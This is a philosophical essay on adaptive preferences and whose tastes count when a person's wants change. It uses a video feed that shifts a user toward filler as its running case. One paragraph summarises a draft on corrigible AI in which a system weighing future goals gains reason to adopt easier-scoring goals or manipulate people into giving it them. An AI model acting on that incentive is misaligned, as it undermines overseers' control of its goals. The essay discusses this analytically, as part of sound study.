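Elster had no definition of an autonomous want, and the philosopher Ben Colburn thinks this made his argument circular (*Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, 2011). Elster treated autonomy as whatever remains once we set the faulty wants aside, but we can't say why those wants are faulty until we know what autonomy is.

Colburn defines autonomous people as those who decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision. To decide for yourself, you must be disposed to judge the thing valuable if you thought about it, even if you never have. Colburn imagines a talented geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever weighing it against a concert career, and he counts the choice as her own. Your thinking must also be independent, and he believes adaptation violates this condition.

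Everyone's thinking is influenced by something, so the difficulty is to say which influences take away independence. Colburn picks out covert influences, which explain a person's preference only as long as the person doesn't know about them. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people in the audience want ice cream in the interval. They think they want it because it is delicious. If someone tells them about the frames, they will either find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or start to see the desire as an intrusion. Either way, the frames no longer explain what they want.

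The fox fits this pattern. He says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, but he couldn't keep believing they were sour if he knew his only reason for thinking so was that he couldn't reach them.

Colburn's test rules out only influences that have to be hidden, not those that merely happen to be. People don't deliberately make themselves hungry or sleepy, so a test that ruled out every want formed unconsciously would rule out the wants behind most eating and sleeping. Hunger passes Colburn's test because learning how it works doesn't change why a person is hungry. Character planning passes too, because the man who sets out to appreciate the good points of the woman who accepted him knows why he now appreciates them. Colburn even allows that someone who fails at this might ask an expert in covert techniques to change his wants, since he makes that decision openly.

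The best argument for the test compares how a person explains a commitment with how others explain it. A harpist may say he practises because playing the harp well is worthwhile, and a friend would say much the same, that he practises because he believes this. But if a cult brainwashes a woman into joining, she may say that she saw the light, and nobody else's explanation would include that. Her own view of what matters doesn't help explain what she does, which is a good reason to deny that she decided for herself.

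Even so, some cases that pass the test look wrong. Colburn mentions someone who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. He classes this as straightforward character planning, but concedes in a note that something may still be wrong with her situation. The woman who wants less than her brothers may also pass. If her family openly taught her that girls deserve less, she can say why she wants less and still want less. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, so he doesn't have to approve of her preference. But then his test doesn't settle her case, which is the one that most needs an answer.

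A test that rules out covert influence can condemn something harmless. Suppose a student takes up difficult music to impress a clever friend and can't admit this without giving up the pretence. Three years later the student loves the music and laughs about how it started. The influence at the start was covert, but nothing seems wrong with the student's love of the music.

The feed is harder to classify. People often like things because they are used to them, and can know this without liking them any less, as when someone says she loves her mother's soup because she grew up on it. If the user likes filler in that way, the feed's influence went unnoticed but didn't need to go unnoticed to work. If the user thinks filler is better, and couldn't go on thinking so after learning that the feed had held documentaries back, the influence was covert.

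The answer matters a lot if Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, is right that satisfying a preference makes a life go better only when the preference has no covert explanation. If the feed's influence counts as covert, satisfying the taste for filler from day 21 on would not make the user's life go better. That removes 80 × 9 = 720 of the 800 points and leaves 80, although the user might still have gained some pleasure from those evenings. Under the same rule, the student's enjoyment of the music would not count for as long as vanity explained it.

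### Standing by a want after learning its history

The philosopher Donald Bruckner replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with a preference merely because a covert influence produced it. He suspects that Colburn confuses the causes of a preference with the reasons that justify it. He also objects that Colburn ignores the difference between what started a preference and what keeps it going. A filmgoer may learn that the flashed frames started her desire for ice cream and still have a good reason to want it, which is that she likes it. In the student's case, vanity started the interest and the music now sustains it.

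On this view, whether a change is objectionable depends on whether the person would reject the resulting preference on reflection. Bruckner adds that they should reflect on both the preference itself and the process that formed it. In practice, this would mean telling them truthfully what they have come to want and how, and asking whether they stand by it.

This test is attractive partly because it doesn't treat adaptation as a fault in itself. Most people fit their careers, homes and friendships to what is open to them. A woman who grew up far from the sea and took up climbing instead of sailing has adapted, and she can tell the whole story without embarrassment. The fox probably can't, at least while he relies on the claim that the grapes are sour. He would pass the test if he learned the truth and said he was still glad to be rid of the craving.

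The woman who wants less food is the counterexample. If everything she has learned about girls supports her view of what she deserves, she will use the same lessons when she reflects on that view. Colburn discusses a similar case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. Her considered opinion is suspect, and her reluctance to wash the dishes may well be more truly her own. But a test that relies on reflection would favor what her upbringing taught her. Friedman used the example against Gerald Dworkin, who defined autonomy as a capacity to assess and change one's wants in light of higher-order wants, meaning wants about which wants to have. The example is a problem for any test based on endorsement, because people's pasts also shape the standards they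 use when they reflect.

It is also unclear how much reflection a test of endorsement should require. After only a little reflection, a person can endorse circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. If the test required full knowledge of every alternative, nobody would pass it.

For the feed, though, the team could apply this test by telling the user that the feed held documentaries back because filler produced a higher total. The user might be angry or might not care. But the feed would already have changed the user's tastes, and whether they can speak for the person who arrived on day 1 is a separate dispute.

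### Wants at odds with flourishing

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about poverty and development, judges adaptive preferences mainly by what people end up with. According to a review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines them as preferences that are "inconsistent with basic flourishing", that people form in conditions that don't support it, and that we believe people might be persuaded to change if they examined them and lived in better conditions.

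The woman who wants less food meets all three conditions if her share leaves her undernourished, her household gives her no more, and she would probably come to want more if she ate well and thought about why she hadn't. We can apply this test without finding out whether she knows where her preference came from. Khader denies that adaptive preferences must be irrational or unconscious, and she avoids saying that bad conditions cause them, because she doesn't want to portray women in poverty as mere victims of circumstance. The third condition resembles Elster's idea of restoring the old options and seeing whether the old want returns, but Khader requires only a reasonable prediction.

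Khader starts from a vague, minimal idea of flourishing rather than a detailed list of what makes a life good. Aid workers then refine this idea by discussing it with the people they hope to help. Khader also argues that people with adaptive preferences fail to want what is good for them only in some respects. For example, a woman who accepts small meals may still insist that her daughter eats properly, and an aid worker can build on that.

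Khader's case against procedural tests is partly practical. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009), she grants that these tests are obviously appealing because they promise to tell an adaptive preference from one that deserves public respect without taking sides about the good life. But she thinks they run into deep problems in real development work. In a later chapter, *Adaptive preferences*, she warns that defining these preferences as failures of autonomy makes others especially likely to discount what deprived people say. For example, an aid worker who decides that a woman's preference isn't really her own has a reason to stop listening to her.

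The reviewer doubts this argument because telling someone that her preference isn't autonomous may be disrespectful or useless and still be true. The objection seems right. Khader's warning gives institutions a strong reason not to act on such judgments, but a weaker reason to think they are never true.

The chapter also separates real adaptive preferences, in which people perpetuate their own deprivation or content themselves with it, from two things Khader warns outsiders not to mistake for them. These are an unfamiliar kind of good life and a sensible response to bad options. In one of the book's examples of a sensible response, a woman risks infection with HIV because she could lose her income and her physical safety if she refused her husband. She doesn't prefer the risk, and she needs better options rather than a lecture about her health.

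The reviewer finds this example odd because safety is itself part of flourishing and the woman is simply choosing the lesser evil. She also asks why anyone would call this a preference when it is only a choice made under bad conditions. That question matters for anyone who infers what people want from their behaviour. A click shows how someone ranks the items on the screen, but not how they would rank items that weren't shown.

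Khader's definition doesn't cover the fox or the feed's user, because grapes and good documentaries aren't part of basic flourishing. For the same reason, it wouldn't cover a rich man whom a hypnotist had made devoted to a brand of watch. She designed the definition as a guide to helping people in poverty, and these omissions don't count against it for that purpose. If we raised the standard from basic flourishing to the best life a person could lead, swapping documentaries for filler would count as a loss, but we would also have to object to the tastes of everyone who has always liked light entertainment. Khader admits that people who still don't want to flourish after full discussion are difficult cases for her theory.

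### When outsiders assume that a life is worse

Applying a substantive test requires knowing which lives are worse, and for disability that is disputed. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who discusses the issue in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), opposes treating disabled people's preferences as adaptive. People who dismiss these preferences, like those who dismiss disabled people's high ratings of their lives, usually assume that a disabled life is worse. An observer who uses that assumption to discard what disabled people say, and then finds no evidence against it, has learned nothing about whether it is true.

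The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* makes a related point. Defining disability as harmful settles whether it is harmful before anyone has looked into it, so the entry sets aside the definition proposed by the philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu.

Barnes defends what she calls the mere-difference view, on which being disabled makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. Kahane and Savulescu object that her defence fails to explain their conviction that causing disability is wrong. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes answers that they badly misread the view and pay too little attention to the special problems of knowledge that arise when philosophers discuss disability.

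Colburn's test is just as easy to misuse. The disabled man may say he prefers his life because of the friends and work he has found since his injury. An observer who suspects he is hiding from grief will expect this answer, because people can't see a covert influence on themselves. Nothing the man says could then change the observer's mind. Colburn doesn't recommend such suspicion, but his test needs a rule for how much evidence an outsider must have before overriding a person's own explanation.

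Barnes's argument has a limit too. The woman who wants less food also testifies that her life is as it should be, but her testimony doesn't settle the matter. Her case differs from the man's because there can be evidence of harm that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of her preference, such as low weight or anaemia. Some disabling conditions also bring pain or an early death. But in many cases the hardship comes from stairs, employers and other people's attitudes, and then outsiders have no independent reason to think that the man is mistaken about his own life.

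Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes two kinds of preference that tend to be grouped together as "adaptive". One kind is a poor guide to what is good for the person, and the other is a poor guide to what a just policy would provide. Begon counts both as non-autonomous but only the first as irrational. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair has stopped wanting to go into town because no bus will take him. His contentment at home may be sensible, but a council still shouldn't cite it as a reason not to make the buses accessible.

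### Is adaptation the problem at all?

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dale Dorsey (2017) argues that if the familiar examples of adaptive preferences are bad, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are bad. He is responding to the many philosophers who treat adaptive preferences as an exception to the rule that we should respect what people want, and so as a reason to revise their theories of morality, justice or personal good.

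Two invented cases suggest that a preference can be bad even if it isn't an adaptation to someone's options. Two women are undernourished and neither wants more food. One stopped wanting it when she learned that she would never get it. The other grew up with plenty to eat, but a religious teacher convinced her that women should eat little. Only the first woman adapted to her options, but it would be strange to think that one has a better claim to a proper meal. Adaptation is also not enough to make a preference bad. The climber who grew up far from the sea adapted to her options too, and nothing is wrong with her preference.

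Elster's comparison of two foxes suggests that the history of a preference matters, because indifference to grapes seems a fair reason to deny them only to the fox who never liked them. A sceptic can reply that the fox who gave up on grapes would still enjoy them if he got them, so denying them to him deprives him of something now, however he became indifferent.

This reply fails once the change is complete, because the feed's user now prefers filler and would gain nothing from a documentary in its place. The sceptic has to object to something else, perhaps that the team had documentaries the user wanted and left them out of the feed.

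To test whether that is all, suppose instead that nobody withheld anything, but a fire destroyed every documentary in the world and the user came to prefer filler in the same way. If the only thing to regret is the loss of the documentaries, the sceptic is right. Someone who also regrets that the user no longer misses them thinks that the adaptation itself matters. I suspect most people would feel some of this second regret, though it is hard to say whether they would be regretting the loss of the want or still the loss of the films.

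Even if Dorsey is right, the history of a person's preference is still a useful clue that they may have lost something while their satisfaction score stayed steady.

### The tests on the five cases

The table shows the result of each test. Its columns follow Colburn, Bruckner and Khader, and the last one lists complaints that would remain if Dorsey were right. Colburn himself discusses the fox, but most of the other entries apply the tests in ways these philosophers might dispute.

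| Who changed | Did the cause have to stay hidden? | Would they stand by the want, knowing its history? | Does it conflict with basic flourishing? | What else might be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fox | Yes | Probably not | No | He misses grapes he would enjoy |
| The woman who wants less food | Not if her family taught it openly | Quite possibly | Yes | She is hungry and the shares are unfair |
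| The disabled man | Not if his own reasons explain it | Probably | Depends on the theory of flourishing | Perhaps barriers that others could remove |
| The student | Not usually | Yes | No | Nothing |
| The feed's user | Unclear | Unknown, but the team could ask | No | The feed withheld documentaries it had |

Only the student's new taste passes every test, at least in the ordinary version of the story. This is somewhat reassuring, because a test that ruled out learning to like difficult music would be useless. No case fails every test. The woman passes both procedural tests if she learned her place openly and believes in it, and the fox and the feed's user pass the substantive one.

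Combining the tests doesn't solve the problem. If failing any one test made a preference objectionable, we would object to the preferences of the fox and the woman, but also to that of the student who began out of vanity. If a preference had to fail every test, we would object to none of the five. It seems better to choose the test to suit the decision. An aid agency deciding whether people need food has good reason to use Khader's. A team that wants to know whether its ratings reflect what its user wanted needs a procedural test, because filler does the user no measurable harm.

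### What an outsider can check

Basic flourishing is the easiest to check from outside, at least for the woman, since a nurse can weigh her and see how the household divides its food. Telling deprivation from an unfamiliar way of living is harder and takes long conversations with the people concerned. The prediction that she would want more in better conditions remains a guess until her conditions improve.

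The reflection test needs the person's own answer and an accurate account of how the want arose, and for most wants no such account exists. The feed is unusual because an outsider could learn from its logs what it offered each day, what else it had available and which versions the team tried and dropped. The outsider could reconstruct more of the user's history than the fox could tell about himself, but couldn't learn from the logs whether the user noticed the change or what reasons the user would have given for it at the time.

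Covert influence is the hardest to establish, since it depends on what would happen if the person knew. The team could explain the feed's history to half of its users, chosen at random, and compare their later ratings with everyone else's. If the informed users rated filler lower, that would suggest their taste for it had depended on not knowing the history. If they didn't, covert influence would still be possible, because Colburn accepts that someone can learn about the flashed frames and still want the ice cream for a new reason.

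## Whose judgement counts, the person before the change or after it?

Suppose the team tells the feed's user exactly how the taste for filler came about, and the user is glad of the change. The user is sincere, but would probably have approved of any change that worked, because people judge a change by the tastes they have after it. Later approval alone therefore can't justify a change.

Disapproving of a change beforehand doesn't by itself make the change wrong, either. The student who came to love difficult modern music might, a year earlier, have dreaded spending whole evenings on it. If the earlier person always had the final say, most teachers of music and literature would be doing wrong.

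The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative when it changes what a person values, and the usual example is becoming a parent. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines someone who prefers to stay childless but knows they would prefer life with a child after adopting one. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge, which influences a choice without removing any options, is legitimate if the people it influences would judge afterwards that it left them better off. A government nudge towards adopting would pass this test, because the new parent would judge that it had. Paul and Sunstein later objected that in such cases people approve only because the nudge changed their values.

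The philosopher Elizabeth Harman found a flaw in the everyday reasoning "I'll be glad I did it", though it seems reasonable as a way to get off the sofa and go for a run. In Pettigrew's version of one of her examples, a woman has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. A child conceived three months later would face no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will be glad, because she will love the child she has and wouldn't exchange them for another, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

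Pettigrew also has a case against asking people both before and after the change, because a ranking doesn't show how much a person's enjoyment of everything has fallen. Someone values life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. After adopting, they would value life as a parent at 12 and a childless life at 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, yet adopting would leave them with a life they hardly value, while without a child they would go on valuing theirs at 120.

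### Wants that people no longer have

The philosopher Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked whether people have any reason to satisfy wants they have lost. Some wants matter only while we have them. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably mean only if I still feel like it then. Other wants don't have this condition. Parfit imagines that he works for fifty years to save Venice, pays regularly into a preservation fund, and then stops caring because of some new passion. If all his wants counted equally, whenever he had them, fifty years of caring about Venice might outweigh everything he wants in the few years he has left, so that it would be irrational for him to stop paying.

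He found this hard to believe, and gave another example from his own life. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted most to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career. As an adult he thought no less of poetry but had no desire to write it. He thought most people would deny that he still had a strong reason to write poems.

This seems to favour the feed. If past wants count for nothing, then by day 60 the wants a person had on day 1 give no reason to show them a documentary. But Parfit used the same cases to ask why, if past wants can be ignored because they aren't present, future wants should count fully when they aren't present either. Anyone who dismisses the old taste on day 60 because it is past needs another reason for having deferred to the new taste for filler on day 1, when it was still in the future.

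Parfit treats wants differently when they rest on values. In a case he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that if the young man thinks those later values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. Telling him that he will be wiser by then doesn't help, because if he believed the later values were better justified, he would in effect already hold them. He might equally expect the change to be a corruption. Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected work.

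So it matters why the feed's user liked documentaries. If the user just found documentaries more fun, losing the taste for them is like Parfit losing his wish to be a poet. If the user watched them because they thought it important to understand the world, then on day 1 they had reason to resist the change, however pleasant the result.

In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian in the nineteenth century acts on a reason of this kind. He is a socialist who will inherit vast estates in a few years and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise to refuse even if he later begs her. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she made the promise to the young man she married, and that her now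 cynical husband, whom Parfit calls a "later self", can't release her from it.

The example is persuasive partly because of the young man's ideals. Suppose instead that a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and then grows generous. By the same reasoning, she would owe it to his younger self to stop him from giving. Most people would not want her to keep that promise, so they must think it matters how good the earlier wants were, as well as when he had them.

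### Preferences about a life as a whole

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book, Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, but going without would soon become very painful. You needn't worry about that, because he would supply the drug free for the rest of your life.

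Some theories of what is good for people add up a person's satisfied desires and subtract the unsatisfied ones, giving stronger desires more weight. Parfit calls these theories summative. Under them, the drug makes your life better because a strong desire satisfied every morning outweighs a mild regret about being an addict, but almost nobody would accept the offer for that reason.

One repair would be to ignore desires that people would rather not have. But a person in agony wants it to stop and would also rather not have that desire, so this repair implies that the agony isn't bad for them. Parfit preferred to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would rather not be an addict. Your morning cravings aren't counted separately, because you already took them into account when you formed that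 preference.

The feed's reward function applies a summative theory to the user's evenings by adding up the wants satisfied each day. Its total rises when the user acquires a want that is easy to satisfy, much as the drug's supplier would gain from such a want. On a global theory, the better feed is the one whose 100 days the user would rather have had. On day 1 the user would choose the mixed feed, with its 30 documentaries.

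On day 60, though, the user might well choose filler even when considering the 100 days as a whole. Parfit's solution works for the drug because the person before and the person after agree. He also discusses a case where they disagree, in which he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and would be glad of either choice once he had made it. He suggests comparing how glad he would be after each choice. The same comparison doesn't favour either feed, because the mixed feed beats filler by 580 to 400 by the original tastes, and filler beats the mixed feed by 900 to 720 by the later tastes, a margin of 180 both times.

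| What the feed shows | By the original tastes | By the later tastes | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries on 30 days, filler on 70 | 580 | 720 | 650 |
| Filler on all 100 days | 400 | 900 | 650 |

If both sets of tastes count equally, the feeds tie at 650. The mixed feed scores higher if the original tastes get slightly more weight, and the filler feed scores higher if they get slightly less.

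### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew has the most developed account of how to choose such weights. He treats a person as a collection of past, present and future selves, and the present self decides for them all. Each self has a local utility for an outcome, meaning how much that self values it. Pettigrew holds that the person should act on a global utility, a weighted average of the local ones.

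In the adoption example he supposes that the person now values a childless life at 12 and a parent's life at 8, but would value a parent's life at 128 after adopting. If the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter, then

global utility of adopting = ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38.

Staying childless would not change the person's values, so its global utility is 12 whatever the weights. The person should adopt, and would still think so afterwards. For the unhappy parent, the same weights give adopting a global utility of ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying childless, so that person should not adopt. Pettigrew concludes that a nudge is legitimate only if the global utilities favour it both before and after.

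His method differs from the table in one respect. It counts only the selves who would exist in each outcome. If the mixed feed runs, the user's tastes never change and nobody with the later tastes ever exists, so it scores 580 at any weights. With w as the weight on the later tastes, filler scores

400(1 − w) + 900w = 400 + 500w,

which is more than 580 when w is above 0.36. At Pettigrew's illustrative weights of three quarters and one quarter, filler scores 525 and the team shouldn't run it. At equal weights it scores 650 and wins. The table has a tie there only because it also lets the later tastes raise the score of the mixed feed, which no user with those tastes would ever watch.

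A future self with intense preferences can decide the result even when it gets little weight. In the adoption example, slightly more than one thirtieth of the weight is enough for the future self to outweigh the present one. Pettigrew ends by calling that nudge legitimate, although he first presented a similar nudge as one that Thaler and Sunstein's test clearly gets wrong. He can reply that the person is free to give the future self less weight, but that weight would have to be very low.

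Simon Goldstein's draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* describes the same problem in an AI system that averages over its present and future goals. The system gets one point for each paperclip it makes. It can keep its present goal and score 1,000, or switch to a new goal that awards ten points for each staple. Switching is worth 500 under its present goal and 5,000 under the new one, so with equal weights it scores 2,750. The system therefore has a reason to acquire goals that award more points for the same work, or to manipulate people into giving it such goals. Goldstein quotes a remedy from Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which is to give a self less weight the further its values are from the present ones. In the staples example, the present goal would need eight ninths of the weight to cancel the gain from switching.

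Averages like these also assume that the user's tastes really have changed, and that the user hasn't merely become a more generous grader.

### Who may set the weights?

Pettigrew largely lets you decide how much weight to give your past, present and future selves when you make a choice. You normally owe every self some weight, unless you find its values morally abhorrent. You may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for you, or to a future self who will bear most of the consequences. Beyond that, you may favour the selves you recognise yourself in, or treat them all alike.

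An outsider who wants to influence you has to find out how much weight you have decided to give your present self and the selves you might become. Pettigrew suggests looking at what you say and at your past choices. If someone says before adopting that they don't recognise the parent they would become, they are probably giving that parent very little weight. But many people have never set any weights, and Pettigrew thinks the outsider then needs strong evidence of how they would set them. He rejects nudging people when nothing yet determines their weights.

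He objects mainly to letting governments shape what their citizens want, which he compares to party political propaganda in schools. Autonomy isn't his main reason, since the new parent's autonomy is intact if autonomy only requires that people endorse their ends on reflection. He adds that his objection to governments may also apply to any actor with great power over a person's life. One video feed among many probably doesn't have that much power, but a service that chose most of what someone read and watched might.

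A team that never discusses how to weight a user's original and later tastes still weights them. In the filler feed, the original tastes last 20 days and the later ones 80. If the user's judgement on each day counts equally, the later tastes get a weight of 0.8 and the feed scores 400 + 500 × 0.8 = 800, which is the total of the nightly ratings. The user never agreed to that weighting, and it depends on how quickly the feed changes their tastes. A feed that took 70 days to change them would give the later tastes a weight of 0.3, and would lose the comparison.

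### Choosing an easily met taste

People sometimes change their own tastes on purpose, and economists have modelled when they would. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, describe people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview judges its results partly by their current worldview, with weight λ (lambda), and partly by the new one, with weight 1 − λ. A trait called "mindset flexibility" determines these weights.

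Suppose the feed has only filler, and a viewer who values it at 4 could learn to value it at 9. Learning to like it is worth 4λ + 9(1 − λ) = 9 − 5λ a day, which is more than 4 for any λ below 1. It is therefore sensible for the viewer to learn to like filler, however attached they are to documentaries, unless they care only about their present tastes. If documentaries are available on 30 days of every 100, the present tastes yield 5.8 a day, and an immediate switch is better only when λ is below 0.64. This is the same 36 percent threshold as before, since 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

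Bernheim and colleagues prove in their appendix that if one worldview "happiness-dominates" another, someone who looks ahead, and cares somewhat less about the distant future, ends up with the dominant one at any λ between 0 and 1. One worldview happiness-dominates another when, roughly, it would make the person value every option more. The later tastes do this for the two feeds, since they give 720 instead of 580 to the mixed feed and 900 instead of 400 to filler.

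For a viewer with λ at 0.8, switching tastes at once would be worth 5 a day, less than the 5.8 she has now. But the model also lets her blend tastes. With one fifth of the new taste, she values a documentary at 8.6 and filler at 5, so she still watches every documentary. She has lost nothing by her original tastes, and by her new ones her 100 days are worth 608 instead of 580. She then takes further steps, and once the blend is half and half, she no longer has any reason to prefer the documentaries. The loss by her original tastes comes late, when she has already discounted it.

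So a person can rationally come to want what is easy to get, through steps that each seem worthwhile at the time, but it doesn't follow that someone else may arrange this. The viewer in the model takes the supply of documentaries as given, while the team controls it. If the team removes the documentaries, learning to like filler becomes the viewer's best response, but that doesn't justify removing them. The theory also assumes that people can choose their worldviews, and many people who have tried to make themselves enjoy exercise will doubt that.

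### What meta-preferences can settle

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. Someone who refuses Parfit's drug expresses one, and so does the young Russian when he pleads with his wife. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, a conference paper in economics, argues that data on such preferences would show what people identify with and who they wish to become, and could refine how economists rank outcomes for welfare.

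People's preferences about their own tastes help most when they stay the same through the change. If the user on day 60 enjoys filler every evening but wishes they still liked documentaries, then the earlier and later user agree, as they do about the drug, and the team has a clear reason to stop. A user could also set Pettigrew's weights directly, by telling the team on day 1 how much any later tastes should count.

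That is a lot to ask of someone who doesn't yet know what the later tastes will feel like. A meta-preference about the method of change is easier to form. A user may not mind which videos they end up liking, yet insist that nobody withhold better ones to shape their tastes. They can know this on day 1 without predicting what they will come to like.

But meta-preferences change too. The middle-aged Russian presumably no longer wants to be a man with socialist ideals. A user who has watched filler for months may decide that wanting serious films was only snobbery, especially if the feed keeps showing slogans about evenings being for relaxing. We then have to ask whether the earlier or the later meta-preference counts, which is the original question again. Designers of AI systems face the same conflict when they let a model's reward function change over time.

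A record of what the user wanted before the feed started is useful because the feed can't have shaped those wants, although parents, advertisers and earlier feeds may have. But the record goes out of date, and a man of forty shouldn't have to live by instructions he gave at twenty merely because he gave them first.

Pettigrew faces a version of this regress, because the weights people give their earlier and later selves also change with time. He answers that the chooser must consider what their other selves value, but not the weights those selves would have set, just as someone choosing for a group must consider its members' interests without adopting each member's view of whose interests matter most. That works for a person deciding about their own life. But in the feed, the team is choosing for the user and its own past or future tastes aren't at stake, so it would still have to ask the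 user for the weights before day 21.

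## Is teaching people to want less wisdom or manipulation?

The feed's team never told its user that their tastes would change, or asked how much the later tastes should count. Several ancient schools also set out to change what people wanted, but they said so, and their pupils came for that. Their advice to want less still seems wise to many readers, but it also benefits anyone who would rather not provide what people want.

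### The case for wanting less

The Stoic Epictetus, in *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus*, says that our opinions, desires and aversions are up to us but our bodies, property and reputations aren't, and that people who set their hearts on what isn't up to them will sooner or later be thwarted and upset. He tells his pupils to want things to happen as they do happen. If a servant steals a little wine, the master should tell himself that this is the price of a calm mind. Epictetus, who had been a slave, also argues that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master, so a person who wants to be free should want nothing that depends on others.

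The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them, whereas a Stoic's happiness isn't supposed to depend on getting them. A Stoic can still eat grapes. Epictetus compares life to a dinner party, where you take a moderate share of a dish when it reaches you and don't long for it before then.

Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, treats pleasure as the aim of life but thinks it takes very little to reach it. He separates natural desires from groundless ones, and says some natural desires are necessary for happiness, for the body's ease or for life itself. He argues that plain food gives as much pleasure as expensive food once hunger has gone, and that people used to plain food fear bad luck less. He doesn't ask anyone to live on little all the time, only to be able to be content with little "if we have not much". In *Principal Doctrines*, he adds that a desire is unnecessary if leaving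 it unsatisfied causes no pain. Hunger hurts, so his advice doesn't support teaching an undernourished woman to want less food, but it would allow the feed's user to give up documentaries.

The Buddha's first discourse, the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, as presented on Access to Insight, an online library of Buddhist texts, lists not getting what one wants as a form of suffering, alongside birth, ageing and death. The Buddha identifies the cause as craving for sense pleasures, existence or non-existence, and says suffering ends when a person gives up craving completely. Epicurus wanted to get rid of far fewer desires. But the Buddha begins the discourse by warning against self-affliction as well as sensual indulgence. The translator Peter Harvey explains on the site that the Buddha had tried extreme asceticism with the five men he was addressing, and had given it up for a more moderate practice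 that kept the body healthy.

The philosopher Hugh Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), uses the Stoics and Epicureans to defend some adaptive preferences. He gives the name "Hellenistic adaptation" to losing a desire because it is unlikely ever to be satisfied and is making you unhappy, as when someone gets over a former lover. He distinguishes this from four other changes:

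- In sour grapes, the person comes to believe, without evidence, that the thing isn't worth having.
- Some people work up disgust for what they can't have and rehearse its faults, though they would take it at once if they could.
- Some keep the desire but come to think it wicked.
- In resignation, people go on wanting things but conclude, after constant failure or constant belittling, that what they want doesn't matter.

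By this account, Nussbaum's Vasanti was resigned to her husband's abuse. She hated it but thought she had to bear it, so she hadn't adapted her preferences. Breakey thinks many of the cases that worry Nussbaum and Sen are like this. If he is right, a teacher who leaves people hopeless hasn't taught them what the Stoics and Epicureans had in mind.

Breakey argues mainly that hopeless desires make people unhappy. They cause anxiety while they last and disappointment when they fail, and they get in the way of desires that a person could satisfy. Some are unpleasant simply to have, like an itch. He also thinks Elster drew too sharp a line between planning one's own character and adapting blindly. Someone who burns old photographs, or tells himself to grow up, is deliberately shaping his wants, though less thoroughly than a Stoic. That argument doesn't cover changes that happen almost unconsciously,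 which Breakey also counts. For those he relies on Bruckner's test of whether people would endorse the want on reflection. He expects that most would, since most people want to be happy.

The argument from happiness depends on the desired thing really being out of reach. Breakey calls an adaptation erroneous when people don't know what else is open to them. His example comes from Epictetus, who said that girls of fourteen notice that men value them only for pleasure and so put their hopes in their looks. The feed's user made the same kind of mistake and gave up a desire that the team could have satisfied.

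### Berlin, Mill and Lukes

Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, described this kind of wisdom as a retreat to an "inner citadel". He compared it to cutting off a wounded leg instead of healing it, then training oneself to want nothing that needs a leg. Berlin granted that self-denial can bring serenity and spiritual strength, but he denied that it makes anyone freer. Someone who hides from an enemy behind locked doors may be freer than a prisoner, but not freer than if he had defeated the enemy. Berlin also noticed that the ideal tends to appeal to people when public life is cruel or closed to them, as in Greece after its democracies fell to Macedon.

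Berlin was attacking the idea that freedom is the ability to do what one wishes. If that were true, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to stop wanting what he denies them. Berlin made the same point about customers and a "hidden persuader", a phrase the journalist Vance Packard had just made famous in a book about advertising. Satisfaction surveys have the same flaw, because conditioning people to want less can raise their scores.

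Epicurus would not cut off the wounded leg, because he counts the desire for a body free of pain as natural. The Buddha's warning against self-affliction is another reason to keep it. He also included craving for non-existence among the causes of suffering, which gives him an answer to Berlin's remark that the retreat from desire leads logically to suicide. A Stoic can reply that the wounded man might still find a cure, while a slave often has no way out. For Epictetus, lameness hinders the leg but not the ability to choose. Berlin could accept all of this, because his claim was about political freedom, which a Stoic under a tyrant lacks even if he lives well.

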